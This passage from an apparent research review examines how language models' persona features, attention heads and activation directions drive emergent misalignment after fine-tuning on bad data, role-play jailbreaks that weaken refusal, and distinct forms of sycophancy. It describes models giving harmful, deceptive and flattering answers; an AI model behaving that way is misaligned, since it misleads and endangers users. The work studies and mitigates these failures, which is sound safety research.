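Zhong and Li say they have identified a direction that mediates the effect on refusal, but not the circuit through which it does so. The components that read the persona direction in their experiments are still unknown. By contrast, the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku show features for familiar names suppressing "can't answer" features, so in that case we know something about both the upstream and downstream features.

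### Personas that come from a prompt

A more natural test of late control starts with a character the model adopts from its prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used 1,100 pairs of a harmful request and a character likely to comply with it. The three models they tested, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% when given the requests alone.

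The Assistant Axis is the difference between the model's average state as its default Assistant and its average state when playing other characters. Lu and colleagues limited how far the state could drift away from the Assistant along this axis. If $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted value,

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $\tau = 3$, a state at 1 along the axis moves up to 3, and a state at 5 does not move. Unlike ordinary steering, this changes nothing while the model behaves like the Assistant.

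The researchers tried several ranges of layers and got the best results at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of general ability. By those depths, dozens of layers had already processed the description of the character, so much of the character's effect on harmful behaviour must depend on what happens later. This supports the general idea of late control better than results from adding a vector at layer 20 can.

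When Lu and colleagues steered the models towards the Assistant, harmful answers became much rarer, while refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, a model playing an extremist suggested boycotts instead of vandalism. Such an answer would probably count as degenerate under Zhong and Li's scoring.

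This fits Zhong and Li's finding that, in their models, the refusal and compliant directions are both nearly orthogonal to the Assistant Axis. The default character seems to avoid harm partly by choosing what to say, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

Removing a persona does not always bring refusal back, either. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a role-play attack on a non-transformer model. Suppressing the persona direction alone left most of the attacks successful. Suppressing it while strengthening the refusal direction worked far better, so the persona was evidently not the only thing keeping refusal weak in this case. The result may not carry over to transformers, since the persona direction pointed away from refusal in the non-transformer models but not in the transformers.

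### Features that fall during fine-tuning

Training a model on bad advice strengthens features like the toxic persona, which can push a model into or out of misalignment. Tom Dupré la Tour of OpenAI looked for features that the same training weakens. From the same dictionary of GPT-4o's features, he took the 1,000 whose activation had fallen most and measured the effect of adding each one back to the misaligned models.

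Several features restored good behaviour. The most effective was the one whose activation had fallen furthest. It brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. The other effective features all increased incoherence.

In web text, this feature is most active on instructional explanations. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and it is the most active feature there. Steering towards it produces clear, neutral and practical answers, while steering away from it produces creative and whimsical ones. Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Of the other nine most effective features, six concern advice or answers to questions, and the other three concern sad news, quotations in official announcements and formal documentation.

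He then tried lowering these features in the original model. Many of the features that were best at re-aligning a misaligned model did little to misalign the original one, which suggests that losing them is often not enough to cause misalignment. He therefore describes the misaligned persona features as active drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protective.

Vetter and colleagues found the same kind of protection in open models they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Strengthening a single suppressed feature in each model reduced misalignment from 21–28% to 1–3%. The features were for assistant role claims in Llama, safety warnings in Qwen and polite expressions of uncertainty in Gemma 2. Vetter and colleagues report no test of weakening these features in a normal model, so the evidence for the asymmetry comes from GPT-4o.

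### How one threshold can produce the asymmetry

It is tempting to conclude that drivers and protective features act on different parts of the model, but the asymmetry doesn't require it. Suppose one later component adds up a driver signal $D$ and subtracts a protective signal $P$, and the model misbehaves only if $D - P$ is greater than 1. With invented numbers:

| State of the model | $D$ | $P$ | $D - P$ | Misaligned? |
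|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 2 | −2 | No |
| Normal, protection removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Normal, driver added | 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned, protection restored | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Fine-tuned, driver removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Adding or removing the driver changes the model's behaviour. The protective signal feeds the same component, but only adding it has an effect. Removing it from a normal model does nothing because there is no driver for it to counteract.

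The protective features might instead strengthen a competing way of writing that makes villainous writing less likely, without affecting the components that produce villainy. This would explain why features for formal documentation and sad news can re-align a model, although neither seems closely related to the Assistant. It would also explain why lowering the assistant feature makes answers whimsical instead of cruel, since few of the many ways not to sound like a helpful assistant are villainous. When Lu and colleagues gave models different roles, they similarly found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant along their axis, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

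The two explanations make different predictions about the later layers. Both kinds of feature are in the same middle layer of GPT-4o, so at any one token they can change each other's effects only in later layers. A researcher could find the components that carry the toxic persona's effect, restore the assistant feature, and see whether those components return to normal. If they stay active while the answers improve, the assistant feature is probably acting through a competing route.

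### Where the division breaks down

Some features don't fit into either group. In Gemma 3 27B, Vetter and colleagues found a feature for science-fiction scenarios about artificial intelligence that becomes more active during fine-tuning. Strengthening it in a normal model produced only 4% misalignment, compared with 62% for the model's "harmful jailbreak persona" feature. Yet lowering it in the misaligned models reduced misalignment to between 4% and 9%. This worked about as well as lowering the jailbreak feature in two of the three fields and clearly better in the third. A feature that causes little misalignment by itself can therefore still contribute to it in a model that is already misaligned.

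The known drivers also leave some misalignment unexplained. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, removed ten misaligned persona features from one layer in each of two models, which reduced misalignment considerably but did not eliminate it. Misalignment can also nearly disappear while a driver remains elevated. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and retrained it on a little correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, but the toxic persona feature did not return to its original level. Perhaps the feature's activation had dropped below a threshold, or the protective features had recovered enough to outweigh it.

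A direction's effect can also depend on which persona is active. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that predicts which of two tasks the default Assistant will choose. Adding it to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other strongly controlled the choice, including when prompts gave the model any of six other characters. On open-ended questions, steering with the same direction made an evil character more evil but did not measurably change how evil the default Assistant was.

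This direction seems to represent how much the current character favours something. Scores along it were higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones under the Assistant, and higher for harmful tasks under the evil character. A test on the evil character alone might have suggested that the direction causes malice. If this reading is right, a persona can change behaviour by changing what the model rates highly, while later components use the rating in much the same way for every character. However, the direction's scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the evil character's actual preferences.

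## Do models made misaligned by different data share circuits?

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice both start to misbehave on questions unrelated to either subject. If they misbehave using the same components, those components probably already existed in the original model, and the training data mattered mostly because it activated them.

Shared components upstream of the persona signal are consistent with both shared computation downstream and a common trigger for separate circuits. Two models might use the same attention heads to write the signal, and the signal might still feed one circuit for power-seeking and another for dangerous health advice. Even two models that matched in every component could handle each kind of misbehaviour separately, so a match between models wouldn't show that different behaviours share a circuit.

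### Similar directions from similar data

Soligo, Turner and colleagues began this line of work in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They computed a difference-in-means direction for each misaligned model from its misaligned and aligned answers. The directions from models trained on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and one model's direction could suppress misalignment in another. They also studied a model fine-tuned by adding very small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to a frozen model. Some adapters contributed to misalignment in general, and others only to misalignment in the training domain.

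Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that how closely the directions agree depends heavily on the form of the training data. The table shows the cosine similarity between the directions of two fine-tuned models, averaged over layers.

| Original model | Training data of the two fine-tuned models | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
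| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The "unpopular tastes" come from a dataset in which the assistant claims odd preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The dataset has nothing to do with medicine, yet the two directions are nearly the same when both datasets are ordinary conversation. When the researchers rewrote the tastes as Python functions, the similarity disappeared. Across the datasets they converted, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the conversational ones.

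The directions could not always substitute for one another either. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. Removing an irrelevant direction should have changed little, so perhaps the code direction partly overlaps with something that restrains misaligned answers in the medical model. However, the comparison did not include removing a random direction as a control.

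In a model trained on code, a difference in means may capture much more than misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that four model families, after training on insecure code, produced much more code in response to questions unrelated to programming. A direction from such a model could mix malice with a habit of writing code. The low cosines therefore don't rule out a shared persona signal, but they show that the convergence Soligo and colleagues found is not universal.

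Vetter and colleagues also found that the form of the data affects how misaligned a model becomes. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated their models' misaligned persona features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these documents produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and nearly a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same documents produced up to 11% misaligned answers and far fewer incoherent ones. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. Conversational text would make that attachment easier.

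### A persona subspace that precedes fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona signal in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before it had been made misaligned. Nadaf gave the model each answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in the residual stream had to come from the description. For each of four domains, including code and sports, Nadaf reduced these differences to the four dimensions that best captured them.

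To compare two such subspaces, let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span them. A natural measure of overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{4}\,\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries after squaring. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random ones in this model. The persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, roughly what we would get by tilting one subspace 45° away from the other.

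That is 657 times the chance level, but it is less decisive than it sounds. When Nadaf repeated the procedure with formal and casual styles, the subspaces overlapped even more, at 0.801, because formality looks much the same whatever the subject. More usefully, the part of the persona subspace common to all domains overlapped the common style subspace by only 0.182, so the persona signal seems to be mostly something other than style.

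Differences in format may also explain the low cosines for insecure code. Holding the words fixed removes those differences, and code then shares the persona subspace about as well as the other domains do. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies used different models.

Nadaf then removed the subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona signal to the original model without fine-tuning raised misalignment steadily with the strength of the addition, up to 45.4%. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

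The removal also eliminated the behaviour the training data was meant to teach, cutting the share of answers with bad advice in the training domain from 90.2% to zero. This measure uses the same alignment scores as the main result, so anything that improves answers in general would lower it. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the subspace carries broad misalignment in particular or the model's general capacity to play a bad character. If reckless medical advice is just one of the things a reckless character does, we should expect the bad advice and the broad misalignment to disappear together. Both main hypotheses also predict this, because neither a shared computation nor separate circuits would start without the signal.

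Removing the subspace after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers, was much less effective and eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Either a trained model's misalignment depends partly on something outside the subspace, or this kind of removal is weaker.

In another experiment, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream, and blocked any change to them along the persona subspace. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. The trained matrices could not learn to write the persona signal directly, so they presumably wrote something else that made later components, with their original weights, produce it. So if a component writes the signal in a misaligned model, training did not necessarily teach it to.

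Whether fine-tuning uses the persona signal may depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code in two ways. Training small adapters moved the model towards the persona direction and made 3.4% of its answers misaligned. Training all the weights on the same data moved the model slightly away from that direction and made 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

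### Three attention heads in common

The study that comes closest to comparing circuits is Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They then computed a misalignment direction for each model from the same 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

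They chose layer 23 of 36 because all three models had moved clearly towards their directions there. To rank the attention heads in earlier layers, they copied one head's output at a time from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far this turned the state at layer 23 towards the direction $v$:

$$R(\text{head}) = \cos\!\big(h^{\text{original with head copied}},\, v\big) - \cos\!\big(h^{\text{original}},\, v\big)$$

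There were 368 heads to choose from. Three of them were among the top five in all three models, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. If the top fives were random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be

$$368 \times \left(\frac{5}{368}\right)^3 \approx 0.0009$$

so chance is not a plausible explanation. The common origin of the models is. All three started with the same heads, fine-tuning changed them only through adapters, and the directions are likely to be similar because they come from the same answers. A head whose original weights already wrote strongly along the common direction would have a good chance of ranking highly every time.

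To test whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir had each misaligned model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with what those heads would have produced in the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers.

| Heads replaced | Medical model | Finance model | Sports model |
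|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Top five | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Random five (average) | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

Replacing the top heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the finance and sports models, without making the answers less coherent. The effect was weaker in the medical model, where replacing the top heads beat replacing random ones by as little as 2 percentage points. The ranking scores fit this pattern, since copying all five heads together into the original model reproduced roughly half of the finance and sports models' shifts towards their directions, but only about a fifth of the medical model's.

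These rates come from nine prompts with 16 answers each. On a broader set of 168 prompts, the three models misbehaved less often, in 27% to 35% of answers, so the nine may be unusually likely to provoke misbehavior. To check specificity, the researchers replaced the medical model's top heads in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, which barely changed its preference between good and bad answers. This makes it less likely that the heads carry the effects of fine-tuning in general, though a single benign model is a weak control.

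### Exchanging the heads

Two models can use the same head for different purposes, so Haseeb and Tahir also exchanged the three common heads between models. They measured a preference $S$, the average log-probability per token of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. With the outputs of the donor's heads in the target model, the share of the heads' usual effect that survives is

$$\frac{S_{\text{donor heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}$$

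For example, the finance model's average preference was 0.013 with its own heads and −0.107 with the original model's. With the medical model's heads it was −0.037:

$$\frac{-0.037 - (-0.107)}{0.013 - (-0.107)} = \frac{0.070}{0.120} = 58\%$$

The per-prompt ratio averages 59% for this exchange, the lowest of the six, while the others range from 83% to 119%. The heads therefore function fairly similarly in the three models, at least when the finance and sports models are the donors.

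The exchange used the same nine prompts and the same fixed answers, which the medical model had written. Nobody has tested whether a model with heads from another model writes misaligned answers of its own. The test also works only if the models share a base model, since head 4 of layer 21 in a Llama model would have no particular relation to the head in the same position in a Qwen model.

A more serious limit is that the training datasets are so similar. Medical, financial and sports advice are very similar in form, and Li and colleagues found that these three datasets lie close together in the original model's activations, far from insecure code. The evidence for a common mechanism would be much stronger if a model trained on insecure code used the same heads.

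### Writers of the direction

Haseeb and Tahir chose heads that write the misalignment direction. A head's score depends only on the state at layer 23, so heads in later layers could not qualify. An earlier head that reads a persona signal and turns it into something else could qualify only if its output also moved the state towards the misalignment direction.

The common heads are thus good evidence that the three misaligned models produce a similar signal in a similar way. That is all a common trigger requires. Shared computation also requires the models to share the components that respond to the signal, which the search did not cover.

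Even the evidence linking the direction to behaviour is indirect. Replacing a head changes its whole output, most of which may lie along other directions, so the drop in misalignment could come from any part of that change. Restoring only the coordinate along the direction, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did for refusal, would show how much of these heads' influence on misalignment passes through that direction.

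### Later layers that nobody retrained

An experiment on preventing misalignment says more about the components that read the signal. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on bad financial advice. They found 20 sparse features at layer 20 of 32 that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on any strengthening of these features. Leaving out averages over tokens, and for features that misalignment strengthens, the training objective is

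$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda \sum_{k} \max\!\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature's activation was 2 in the original model and fine-tuning raises it to 5, the penalty is 9. If fine-tuning lowers it to 1, there is no penalty. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

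The features came only from the finance model, but penalising them reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six training domains. Penalising random features did not have this effect. Different kinds of bad data therefore seem to act through some of the same features, which is consistent with the convergence of directions.

Unlike in Nadaf's experiment, the models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on, with a relative loss of only about 4%. One likely reason is that the penalty allows each feature to be as active as it was in the original model, whereas Nadaf removed the persona signal entirely. That original level of activity may be enough for a model to give bad advice on one subject. The bad advice might also use features outside the 20. Either way, narrow and broad misbehaviour are easier to separate than Nadaf's result alone suggests.

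Ustaomeroglu and Qu also repeated the experiment with layers 21 to 32 frozen, so that fine-tuning could change only the first 20 layers. Without the penalty, misalignment still reached 38%, compared with 40% when every layer was trainable. The later layers could therefore turn the altered state into misaligned answers without fine-tuning. With the penalty, misalignment fell to 3%.

When the later layers are frozen during training, models trained on different data have identical weights there, so they cannot have learned different ways to process the signal in those layers. They can still differ in which later components become active, and one model may use separate components for different kinds of misbehaviour.

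Training for longer brought the misalignment back despite the penalty. To find where the new signal came from, the researchers replaced the state at layer 20 with the original model's state for every token of the answer. The misalignment disappeared even though the layers above kept their fine-tuned weights, so the signal must have been present by layer 20. The researchers then searched that layer and found other features that could steer the model into misalignment. Penalising both sets of features kept misalignment lower for longer.

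So more than one set of features at the same layer can lead to broad misalignment. The old and new features might act through the same later edges, as the three refusal vectors did, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not trace either set through the later layers.

### Misalignment spreads across subjects more than tasks

The misaligned models' behaviour offers some indirect evidence about how they are organised. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations, then tested each model on all 12.

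Changing the subject had little effect on misalignment. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring was also a harmful tutor in other subjects. Changing the task usually reduced misalignment more, although misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a second model (the student) to match the predictions of a misaligned model (the teacher). The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from two students whose teachers were Qwen3 14B models.

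| What the teacher was trained to do badly | Medical tutoring | Financial tutoring | Medical advice | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65 | 45 | 75 | 26 |
| Sports summaries | 9 | 11 | 22 | 25 |

The student of the tutoring model was worse at giving medical advice than at tutoring, so the match between tasks can't be the only factor. Askin and colleagues found that prompts with more room for a coherent harmful answer produced more misalignment, and it is easier to give a dangerous recommendation than to write a dangerous summary of a harmless passage. But room for harm can't explain the whole pattern, since the two students faced the same prompts and differed greatly on tutoring.

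A shared hub with branches fits these results best of the four possibilities set out earlier. Components common to all subjects would carry the persona signal into branches for tasks such as tutoring and summarising. Completely separate circuits for each subject fit the results poorly. If all subjects shared a single computation, we would still need to explain why the task matters so much.

Models fine-tuned on different data could share a circuit and still give harmful answers to different prompts if the difference arises upstream of that circuit. Fine-tuning on tutoring might teach the model to raise the persona signal mainly when it sees a request for tutoring. One set of later components could then produce all the harmful answers, and summaries would be mostly harmless because requests for them raise the signal only weakly. Li and colleagues have some evidence for this kind of dependence.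 They measured how far each test prompt lay from the training prompts in the original model's activations, and found that the fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to nearer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, using the best layer for each.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a general evil persona, because models prompted to be evil showed no such relation on average. But the correlation under an evil prompt ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across the four models they compared, and in Olmo it was about as strong as after fine-tuning. A persona that fine-tuning has tied to certain kinds of prompt would also produce the pattern.

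The task effect may occur without a persona. Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, in which each task had two valid answers. In one task, the model could repeat either the last step of a sequence or the first. They trained the model to give one kind of answer, then fine-tuned it to give the other for a single combination of task and domain. The change spread more to other domains than to other tasks, although neither answer was harmful and there was no character to infer. Some of the spread from medical to financial tutoring could therefore be ordinary generalisation within a task.

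In the artificial setting, changes also spread further across domains when the model had learned the task well. Askin and colleagues suggest that well-learned tasks use computations shared across domains, but they did not examine the model's internal components.

Repairing the models depended much less on the task. Fine-tuning on good answers from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. We would expect this if this fine-tuning switched off a common signal. Another possible explanation is that the original models' extensive safety training made good behaviour easy to restore by any route.

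### Same rate, different misbehaviour

If one signal fed one computation, the signal's strength should determine how much of each kind of misbehaviour a model shows, so two versions of the same model with the same overall rate of misalignment would misbehave in the same ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) profiled 104 fine-tuned models, made from eight original models and 13 datasets, by measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour in each. The misalignment rate on eight standard questions tracked the overall amount of change well, but it left about 40% of the variation between the profiles unexplained.

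Among pairs of models with identical rates, the median difference on the behaviour where the two models differed most was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. The same comparison between repeated samples of test questions for a single model gave 0.07. Many of the pairs compare different original models, which could differ for reasons unrelated to the training data. But the datasets also had different effects when Domingues and colleagues averaged over the same eight models. Training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and training on wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31, though neither produced any misaligned answers to the standard questions.

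So a single signal of varying strength is too simple an explanation for the models' different profiles. The profiles could come from separate downstream circuits, or from several persona signals that different data raises in different proportions. The second explanation is plausible, given how differently the toxic persona and sarcasm features affected GPT-4o.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how active the signals are on each kind of prompt and then trace them through the later layers. No published study seems to have traced a misalignment direction downstream for several kinds of misbehaviour, either within one model or across models trained on different data.

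## Do behaviours under one trait label use the same machinery?

Work on sycophancy comes closest to comparing several behaviours inside one model. The label covers agreeing with a false claim, praising weak work and backing down in an argument, and a model could do each through a different mechanism. Researchers found a small circuit that carries a sycophancy direction to the output, but this doesn't show whether the behaviours share a mechanism, because the search averaged over all the sycophantic answers.

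### Three ways to give in

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah compared three kinds of sycophancy. They used 948 short situations in which somebody feels pressure to agree, such as a manager asking an employee to approve misleading figures. They used system prompts to instruct Gemma 2 9B to respond as a warm character who agrees to keep harmony, an ingratiating one who agrees to win approval, or a conflict-avoiding one who agrees for fear of a backlash. A neutral character and an anti-sycophantic one served as controls.

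The three kinds of sycophancy produce very similar answers. In one situation, a doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. All three sycophantic characters thanked the doctor and kept quiet about the doubts, while the neutral one asked to discuss the treatment. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified which of the five characters had written an answer in 57.8% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

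The controls account for much of that accuracy. GPT-4o-mini recognised 92% of the anti-sycophantic answers, but 72% of the ingratiating ones, 49% of the warm ones and 19% of the conflict-avoiding ones. Its average for the three sycophantic characters was 46%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same overall accuracy, but it recognised the conflict-avoiding character twice as often and the warm one less often.

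A simple classifier applied to the residual stream at the end of the prompt told the characters apart perfectly at all six layers examined, the earliest of which was layer 14. But each character had one fixed description, so the classifier only needed to detect which description the prompt contained.

To address this, the researchers wrote 80 more scenarios with no character description, in which the situation supplied the motive. A classifier trained on these separated the three kinds of sycophancy with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each kind had its own sort of situation (a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion, a hostile colleague), so the classifier may have recognised the situations instead. In a harder test, the researchers used a classifier trained on the character descriptions to sort the new scenarios. After they corrected for the overall shift that a description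 causes, its accuracy was 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, compared with 33% by chance. Descriptions and situations therefore seem to produce some of the same signals.

### Separation, effect and wording

The states for the three characters were furthest apart, relative to their spread, at layer 18 of 42, but their causal effect peaked later. Jain and colleagues measured this effect by removing 32 directions that captured each character's difference from the neutral one and checking how far the next-token probabilities moved. The effect was largest at layer 22 for the warm character and at layer 26 for the conflict-avoiding one. It stayed very small throughout for the ingratiating character.

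The researchers also converted the state at each layer into token scores, skipping all later layers. The resulting predictions hardly differed between characters until about layer 23 and differed most at layers 32 and 33.

This order is plausible, since a model has to represent a character before it can act on it. The last stage is the least certain, because the differences in prediction had almost vanished again by layer 40. Their earlier peak may be an artefact of computing token scores from a state that later layers have not yet processed.

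### Inducing a mode and removing it

Adding eight of a character's directions to the neutral run at layer 18 recovered 98% of the shift for the ingratiating character, 86% for the warm one and 40% for the conflict-avoiding one. The last figure is unstable, since four directions recovered 153% and sixteen only 12%. Removing directions from a run that already had the character scored below 7% in every case.

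Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents each mode redundantly, so the directions are enough to induce a mode but not needed to sustain it. They also removed the directions only at the last token of the prompt, so later attention heads could still read the character's description at earlier positions.

However, the scale makes removal look weaker than it is. The score is

$$\frac{D_{\text{mode}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{zeroed}} - D_{\text{random}}}$$

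where $D$ is the change in the next-token probabilities (measured as KL divergence) after removing the character's directions, removing as many random directions, or setting the layer's whole output to zero. Zeroing a layer wrecks the model's predictions altogether, which is a much bigger change than turning a sycophantic character into a neutral one.

Other results in the study allow a rough check. At layer 40, the warm character's predictions differed from the neutral character's by only 0.11, while zeroing a layer seems to have changed them by about 1.6. Even a removal that turned the warm character's prediction into the neutral one would then score only about

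$$\frac{0.11}{1.6} \approx 7\%$$

The actual removal scored 6.3%. So the gap between inducing a mode and removing it may be much smaller than the difference in raw percentages, at least for the warm character. The test also covers only the first token of the answer, and sycophantic and neutral characters may well start with the same word.

### Mostly the same attention heads

According to the study's abstract, the three modes use "distinct attention circuitry", but its experiments suggest that they mostly share the same heads. Jain and colleagues ablated each of the 96 heads in the six layers they examined. They counted a head as selective for a character if ablating it disrupted that character's predictions more than 1.5 times as much as the average for the other two. By this measure, 26 heads were selective for the warm character and none for either of the others.

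Even the warm character's dedicated heads may partly reflect a difference in sensitivity. The researchers give separate figures for six heads in layer 22, and ablating any of them disrupted the warm character most. Two of the six are heads they describe as a hub for all three modes, but one of these has a ratio of about 2 on the rounded figures, which would make it selective too. If the warm character's predictions are more sensitive to damage of any kind, many heads will seem dedicated to it and none to the others, as the researchers found. Dividing each head's effect on a character by the average effect of all heads on that character would correct for this.

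The same hub head attended more to the character's description under all three sycophantic characters than under the neutral one, and the increase was almost the same for all three. This could mean the head responds to sycophancy in general, but the neutral description is also less than half as long as the others, so the head had less text to attend to.

The ablations don't show whether these hub heads write the sycophancy signal or read it. If they copy information from the description, the behaviours may share only the heads that write the signal.

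### Agreement and praise

The three characters all agree with the user, but for different reasons. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three different behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could answer correctly, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour.

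In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but their cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the two side effects averaged 1.0 point.

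The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement could not increase. A direction that made the model agree with everything would have given the same result. In the reverse test, steering against genuine agreement had little effect on sycophantic agreement, but sycophantic agreement was already close to zero and had little room to fall.

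A harder set of questions avoids part of this problem, because the unsteered model endorsed misinformation in about half of its answers. Steering was still selective on these questions, but less so. The intended effect was 4.5 times the side effect for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 times for genuine agreement.

Still, the two directions could differ even if the same components produce both kinds of agreement. The behaviours differ by definition in whether the claim is true, so a model that tracks whether claims are true would have a different internal state for each.

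There is better evidence that praise is separate from agreement. Praise could have increased when the researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement, but it hardly did. Steering towards praise also had little effect on agreement in the Qwen models. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, it changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by about 8 points.

A single sycophancy vector, averaged over mixed examples, can change both praise and agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues studied only the directions for these behaviours, so the two might still use some of the same later components.

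### Less sycophancy without more refusal

Sycophancy and refusal have different labels, but they could plausibly share a cause. A model that is too eager to please might flatter people and also help them do harm. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether reducing sycophancy strengthens refusal.

In each of three Qwen3.5 base models, the researchers found the sparse feature that differed most between sycophantic and independent answers to the same requests, and confirmed that steering with it changed sycophancy. They then fine-tuned the models on sycophantic answers while adding the feature's direction to the residual stream. The added direction pushes the model towards the training answers, so training needs to build less sycophancy into the weights. The researchers removed the direction before testing.

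Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this reduced sycophancy by 43.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 53.5 in the largest. Refusal of 296 plainly harmful requests fell by 7.1 points in the smallest model and rose by 1.7 in the largest. In the middle-sized model, applying the feature strongly also reduced sycophancy substantially and refusal slightly. Random directions could match the gains in refusal, so the small gain in the largest model may be unrelated to sycophancy.

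Subtracting the direction during training made the models more sycophantic, but this did not consistently weaken refusal either. This is more striking because harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of conflict that Wang, Zou and Wu used to find the sycophancy feature, so the trait as they defined it already overlapped with a failure to refuse.

The two behaviours did move together under social pressure. The researchers added a sentence or so to the same harmful requests, urging the model to comply by appealing, for example, to trust or disappointment. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers had reduced refusal of these requests by 8 to 28 points. Selected models trained with the added direction refused 15 to 26 points more often than the ordinary fine-tuned ones. In the largest model, this reversed about 95% of the drop in refusals.

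### One value, two behaviours

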